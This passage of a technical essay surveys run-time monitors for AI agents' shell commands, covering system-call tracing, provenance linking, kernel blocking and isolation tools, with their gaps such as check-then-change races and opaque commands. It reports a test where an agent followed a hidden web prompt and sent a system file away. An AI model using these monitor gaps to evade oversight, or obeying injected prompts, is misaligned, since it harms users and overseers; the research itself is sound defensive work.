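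*Operationalizing CaMeL* objects that even this subset of Python has features, such as exceptions and reflection, that make static analysis difficult. It recommends a new language designed for security, with simple conditions and limits on how many times loops repeat. The objection matters less for a rule about a single call, because the interpreter has the call's actual arguments. It matters more for information leaks, since a plan can reveal a secret just by stopping with an error. A simpler language makes such leaks easier to rule out.

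### Does waiting restore soundness?

Waiting for expansion removes much of the uncertainty about what the text will become, but expansion may itself run commands. PaSh-JIT never runs a command substitution during its own expansion, but the shell still can. In the word-counting script, `$(ls "$IN")` is in the first line of the loop, which PaSh-JIT leaves unchanged, so the shell runs `ls` without calling PaSh-JIT. This is harmless in a tool for speeding up scripts, but a sound monitor would have to check the inner command before it runs, and then the outer command once the inner one's output is available. CaMeL's interpreter works in roughly this way, since it checks a tool call inside another expression as a separate call.

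By the time a monitor checks a later command, earlier ones have already taken effect. Consider two lines from a script:

```
mv report.txt archive/
cp "$NEW" "$DEST"
```

Suppose that DEST names a file outside the project folder and the policy forbids writing there. The monitor allows the first line and refuses the second. It is still sound, because the script stopped before the forbidden write. But the report is now in the archive and the script is unfinished. Checking the whole script in advance would have stopped it before anything moved, but might also have blocked many harmless scripts. Lazarek and colleagues list late error detection and overhead among the drawbacks of run-time monitoring, and they describe the effects of shell programs as "often irreversible". Neither PaSh-JIT nor CaMeL solves this problem. PaSh-JIT doesn't need to undo a script's work, and if CaMeL blocks the third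 call in a plan, an email from the first call has still gone out.

The state can also change between the check and the command. If a monitor approves the expanded words but then gives the shell the original text, the shell expands it again and may get a different result. PaSh-JIT avoids this when it succeeds, because it runs code it generated from the expanded words. When it falls back to the original text, the shell expands the text itself. For `eval`, a checker can avoid a mismatch by passing the interpreter the exact string it checked.

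Once the interpreter has expanded a command, its words are fixed, but the files they name can still change. PaSh-JIT deals with part of this problem because it sometimes starts a command while earlier ones are still running. It records which files each running fragment reads and writes, and makes a new fragment wait for any running fragment that conflicts with it. If PaSh-JIT can't determine what the new fragment does, it waits for all the running fragments to finish before starting it. Kallas and colleagues used a model checker, a tool that explores every state of a simplified design, to verify that two conflicting fragments never run at the same time.

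PaSh-JIT's server expands and analyses a fragment before waiting for conflicting fragments to finish. This order is safe for variables, because the fragments still running can't change them. But they can change files, so a monitor whose verdict depended on files would have to wait before checking. Even then, waiting would protect only against fragments that PaSh-JIT manages, and another program could still replace a file after the check. Monitors of system calls have the same problem.

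Expansion doesn't make opaque commands any easier to check. `make test`, for example, contains no variables or patterns to expand, so waiting for expansion gives a monitor no new information. PaSh-JIT relies on hand-written descriptions of what each command reads and writes, and it doesn't try to parallelise a command that has none. A monitor could use the same kind of description and refuse commands that lack one.

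CaMeL's interpreter doesn't examine the code inside its tools either. This is easier to manage than with a shell, which offers thousands of programs, because a designer can give an agent a few narrow tools and write a policy for each one. If one of the tools is a shell, the interpreter can check where the command's text came from, but it can't determine what the command will do.

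## Tracing system calls and holding back effects

Waiting for word expansion doesn't show what `make test` will do. But to open a file, start another program or contact another machine, a program written in any language has to make a system call, which is a request to the operating system's core, the kernel. Software that records or blocks system calls can therefore monitor an opaque command without analysing its code.

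### From a script to its system calls

This harmless script counts the lines that mention apples in two text files and saves the counts:

```
files="one.txt two.txt"
eval "grep -c apple $files" > counts.txt
```

Leaving out routine details, the script makes these system calls:

```
openat   counts.txt, for writing
clone    start a copy of the shell
execve   /usr/bin/grep with arguments -c, apple, one.txt, two.txt
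openat   /usr/lib/libc.so.6, for reading
openat   one.txt, for reading
openat   two.txt, for reading
write    the two counts
exit
```

`openat` opens a file, `clone` starts a new process, and `execve` replaces that process's program with `grep`. The variable and the `eval` don't appear in these calls because the shell handled both inside its own process. Typing the `grep` command directly would have produced almost the same calls. A Python program that built its code as text and then evaluated it would also have to open the two files to read them.

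The list includes a file that the script never mentions, `libc.so.6`, a library of common functions that `grep` loads when it starts. A monitor can enforce a rule against writing outside the project folder just by checking where `counts.txt` is, without predicting any text.

### What system calls leave out

System calls don't show why a program is doing something. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentSight* that an agent writing a data analysis script looks the same at this level as a compromised agent writing a malicious one, because both create a file and put text in it.

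Tracing also misses events inside a process that don't lead to a system call, such as evaluated JavaScript changing a variable. If two agents share a process, the process ID doesn't identify which of them acted.

A monitor in the kernel can see the address of the other machine and the amount of data, but usually not the contents, because the program encrypts them before passing them to the kernel. AgentSight reads the agent's conversations with its language model by attaching probes to the functions that encrypt and decrypt the traffic. This again requires looking inside the process, and it works only if AgentSight's developers have found the right functions in the library that the agent uses.

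### Recording and blocking

Some tools let each system call go ahead and record what happened, while others hold the call until they have checked it. Garfinkel's *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003) describes Janus, a sandbox that holds calls. When a program asks to open a file, Janus's kernel module puts the program to sleep and notifies a separate process that has the policy. That process asks for the details and decides whether to allow the call. If it does, the kernel opens the file as usual. Otherwise, the program gets an error and the file is not opened.

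*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorder for AI agents that updates its records only after an operation has succeeded. This keeps failed attempts out of the history, which helps an investigator. But by the time the recorder logs a forbidden write, the file has already changed. A monitor that enforces a policy has to finish its check before the call takes effect.

Garfinkel notes that recording system calls is harder than blocking them in some respects. A sandbox can fail closed by denying a call that would make later calls difficult to interpret. A passive recorder must interpret whatever the program does, and the program may make calls faster than the recorder can analyse them.

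### Classic design problems

Garfinkel sorts the mistakes made while building Janus into five categories:

- The monitor replicates the operating system's behaviour incorrectly.
- It overlooks indirect paths to a resource.
- Something changes between the check and the action.
- It permits an unsafe part of a complex interface.
- Denying a call has side effects on the program.

The first problem resembles the mismatch between a monitor's model of the shell and the shell that runs. Janus originally kept its own record of some facts about each program's network connections, and this record could differ from the kernel's. Experienced Unix programmers had written that code and several other people had reviewed it, but nobody noticed the mistake until a rewrite several years later. Janus also made errors when it worked out for itself which file a path referred to. In both cases, it was better to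 get the answer from the kernel.

These problems matter for soundness because a monitor can apply a precise policy to the wrong facts. Researchers still study them, for example in Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and Dionysiou's *Clair Obscur*.

### Connecting system calls to an agent's request

An agent can make a huge number of system calls while handling one request. A developer investigating a deleted file needs to know which of the agent's decisions led to the deletion. Several recent systems try to link system calls to the decisions that caused them. Most use eBPF, a Linux feature that checks that small programs are safe, then runs them inside the kernel when chosen events occur.

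AgentSight records the agent's exchanges with its model, along with the programs the agent starts, the files it opens and the connections it makes. It links a system call to a model response using three clues: whether the process descends from the agent, whether the call came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the response, and whether names in the response match the call's arguments. A second language model then checks the combined record for anything suspicious.

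In one test, Zheng and colleagues asked an agent to build a program whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt and sent a system file to another machine. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its goal. This helps an investigator, but the agent had already sent the file. The other two case studies involved an agent stuck in a loop and a team of six agents that delayed each other. Three case studies can't show how often AgentSight misses an attack or raises a false alarm.

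*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that AgentSight's clues fail when an action is delayed. Suppose an agent writes a backup script and schedules it to run every night. The system scheduler starts the script hours later, perhaps after the agent has exited, so the new process doesn't descend from the agent and falls outside the time window.

AgentLoupe instead attaches a label to everything the agent touches:

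```
model exchange 7        the agent's process gets label 7
agent writes backup.sh  the file gets label 7
scheduler runs it       the new process gets label 7
```

In two case studies, AgentLoupe traced a scheduled job to the exchange that created it, and a command to an instruction saved in a file during an earlier session. But labels can spread too far, since any process that opens a labelled file may pick up its label. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label with each independent prompt. Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often AgentLoupe makes a wrong link or misses a real one.

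Agent-Warden also passes marks between processes and files, but doesn't try to recover what the agent intended. When a marked process ends, Agent-Warden marks its parent too, even if no data passed between them. This over-approximates the agent's influence so that short-lived helper programs don't break the chain of marks. In a controlled test, Agent-Warden reconstructed a chain of events that passed through a file and was missing from the application's own log.

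*ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) links commands to processes more cautiously. An agent's report of a command doesn't prove that the command ran, so ExecWeave keeps these reports separate from what it observes on the machine. It links a command to a process only if exactly one observed process fits. In tests, it correctly made no link when several processes fitted. But it made false links when evidence was missing, because a wrong process can be the only one that fits if the right one was never observed. ExecWeave's portable version checks the machine at intervals, so it can miss processes that start and finish between checks.

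| System | How it links actions to the agent | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | ancestry, timing and matching names | 0.4% to 4.9% |
| AgentLoupe | labels on processes, files and connections | 4.5% to 8.0% |
| Agent-Warden | marks on processes and files | 0.2% to 3.5% |
| ExecWeave, portable version | a single matching process | 62.3% to 408.8% (medians) |

The developers used different machines and tasks, so their figures allow only a rough comparison of the systems. However, Bao and colleagues ran AgentSight on the same three tasks as AgentLoupe, and AgentSight added 1.7% to 4.5% overhead. Recording inside the kernel seems to add little enough overhead for everyday use with an agent.

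### Blocking calls that don't fit the task

Argus, which Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026) present in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, also blocks actions. It captures the user's task and checks whether the agent's system calls are consistent with it. Fixed rules settle common cases, and an analysis of meaning handles those the rules can't. When Argus detects a violation, it holds the operation, ends only the process responsible and gives the agent an explanation so it can try another approach. If the agent uses up its limited retries, Argus ends the session.

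The researchers tested Argus with four language models on 126 attack runs and 43 harmless ones. Its success rate against attacks ranged from 61.1% to 100% across the models, averaging 74.1%, and agents kept between 96.8% and 98.4% of their usefulness on harmless tasks. Argus therefore reduces the risk considerably, but it isn't sound for the policy "does only what the user's task requires", because it can hold a call in time and still be wrong about whether the call belongs to the task.

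Other designs start from an explicit list of permissions. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes a privileged program that works out, before each tool runs, which files and network addresses the tool may use. The program installs this list in the kernel, and the same limits apply to every process the tool starts. The list could still permit too much, but checking whether a call is on it takes no judgment. However, someone has to write down the permitted actions in advance, which is hard for an open-ended task, as the Argus paper notes of similar systems.

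### Running a command on a private copy

Blocking a call can leave a command half finished. An alternative is to let the command finish in isolation, inspect the changes, and then keep or discard them. *One Way Isolation*, an older paper by Sun, proposed this for administrators who want to test a new configuration before it affects a working system. This approach is a practical version of the edit automaton, the theoretical monitor that holds back actions until they prove acceptable.

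The tool `try`, which Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, does this for ordinary Linux commands. It places an empty, writable layer over the real files. The command reads the real files through this layer, but anything it writes stays in the layer, and a deletion only adds a marker that hides the file. Here is one of the paper's examples, a command that deletes temporary files:

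```
try -n find . -name '*tmp*' -delete
```

`find` runs normally and appears to delete the files. `try` then reports that `find` would have deleted the folder `tmp_build` and the file `tmp.log`. The option `-n` discards the changes, and without it the user can apply all, some or none of them.

Lamprou and colleagues also apply `try` to a short script with the same fault as the Steam updater. The script seems to delete the user's files, but the deletions exist only in the private layer. SaSh had to analyze variables and failed commands to predict that accident, whereas `try` lists the resulting deletions.

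A monitor could use this for `make test`. It would run the tests in isolation, then apply the changes if every changed file is inside the project folder. It should apply the changes it checked rather than run the tests again, because a second run might behave differently. `try` can already filter changes by path, so a person wouldn't have to read the list. People tend to stop paying attention to long lists, as they do with frequent approval prompts. An optional module in `try` uses a language model to summarise the changes, but then the decision depends on whether the summary leaves out anything important.

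`try` isn't a sound monitor as it stands, because its developers designed it to guard against everyday mistakes and explicitly say it doesn't cover programs that try to defeat it. It can hide chosen files from a command, which helps because discarding a command's changes doesn't undo what the command has read.

### Which effects can wait

hS, a system that Liargkovas, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe in *hS*, postpones effects in order to run scripts faster. It starts later commands early, each in its own isolated layer, while earlier ones are still running. Consider this script:

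```
sort names.txt > sorted.txt
wc -l prices.txt > total.txt
head sorted.txt > top.txt
```

hS can run all three lines at once. It traces their system calls to find out which files each one uses. The second line uses none of the first line's files, so hS can keep its result and apply it when its turn comes. The third line reads `sorted.txt`, which the first line writes. If it started too early, hS discards its result and runs it again.

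A safety monitor needs the same kind of conflict check. Suppose the user edits a file while the agent's command is changing a private copy of it. Applying the agent's version afterwards could overwrite the user's edit, even though the command itself was harmless.

Liargkovas and colleagues divide effects by whether hS can postpone them:

| Can wait | Cannot wait |
|---|---|
| changes to ordinary files and folders | network communication |
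| changes to shell variables and settings | messages to other running programs |
| a change of current folder | signals, such as a request to stop another program |

The edit automaton has the same limit, since it can't hold back a message whose sender needs the reply to continue, such as a request to download a package. If a command tries to use the network while hS is running it early, hS blocks the attempt, discards the command's results and later reruns it without isolation. A safety monitor would instead have to refuse the command or apply a separate network policy.

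`try` leaves the network available unless the user turns it off. Students who ran whole agent sessions under `try` could discard unwanted changes to their files, including changes the agent made after reading misleading information online. They couldn't use it to recall an email the agent had already sent.

### The cost of isolation

Both tools add a fixed delay to every command. `try` takes about 165 milliseconds to run a program that creates no files. hS adds 217 milliseconds per command, so a session of 300 commands would take about 65 seconds longer, which is noticeable but probably tolerable.

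| Test | Running time compared with normal |
|---|---|
| `try` on five scripts written by ChatGPT | 1.1 to 1.9 times |
| `try` on five projects' automatic checks before saving a version | 1.0 to 1.3 times |
| `try` on many short runs of basic commands | 1.7 to 8.3 times |
| hS on eight sets of scripts, one command at a time | 1.02 to 1.49 times |
| hS writing one large file | 3.2 to 3.4 times |
| hS creating thousands of small files | 6.2 to 7.2 times |

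The fixed delay matters most for very short commands. Lamprou and colleagues also compared `try` with the preview modes that some commands offer, which report what a command would do without running it. `try` took between 4.9 and 82.6 times as long, but the difference in seconds was small, with averages of 0.26 seconds for `try` and 0.03 for the preview modes. Actually running the command can also give a more accurate report. The preview mode of `rsync`, a program for copying files, omitted some effects that `try` reported.

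Commands that create many files are a more serious problem for coding agents, since installing libraries or compiling a large project can create thousands. With `try`, a program that created 10,000 small files took 11 seconds to run, including 6.3 seconds to leave the isolated environment.

hS made scripts 2.6 times faster on average despite these costs, because it ran independent commands at the same time. An agent that sends one short command and waits for the result would get the delay without much of the gain.

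### Stopping a script just before the damage

In 2025, Lazarek and colleagues proposed a monitor for scripts that can't be shown safe by analysis before they run. The monitor would have specifications of what the script should and shouldn't do, and would halt the script when it was about to take a dangerous action. They call this principle "better late than sorry". They didn't build or measure such a monitor.

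The proposal would avoid refusing a whole script because of one unclear line, but as usually happens with late checks, earlier lines would already have taken effect. Isolation would solve this for changes to files. If the script that moved a report into an archive had run in a private layer, discarding the layer would leave the report where it was.

### Which policies become enforceable

A monitor that checks each system call before it takes effect can enforce limits on files, programs and network addresses without predicting what a command will do, which avoids many false refusals. If the policy forbids writing outside the project folder, `make test` can run as long as it writes only inside that folder, even if the same command would break the rule on another machine. The guarantee holds only if the monitor covers every process the command starts and every route to the protected resource,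 nothing changes between the check and the action, and the kernel works correctly.

| Policy | Can a monitor of system calls enforce it soundly? |
|---|---|
| Write only inside the project folder | Yes, by checking each write or by checking the changes before applying them |
| Start only programs on a list | Yes, but a listed interpreter can still run any code |
| Contact only addresses on a list | Yes, but the monitor doesn't control what the program sends to them |
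| Never reveal the contents of a private file | Only through a stricter rule, such as denying access to the file |
| Delete only files that the user no longer needs | No, because system calls don't contain the user's wishes |
| Do only what the user's request requires | No, because someone has to interpret the request |

Limits like these still allow harm inside the project folder, where a test run could overwrite a week of unsaved work. The monitor could prevent that by making the source files read-only during tests, or by holding back changes until someone reviews them. Neither would suit an agent whose task is to edit those files.
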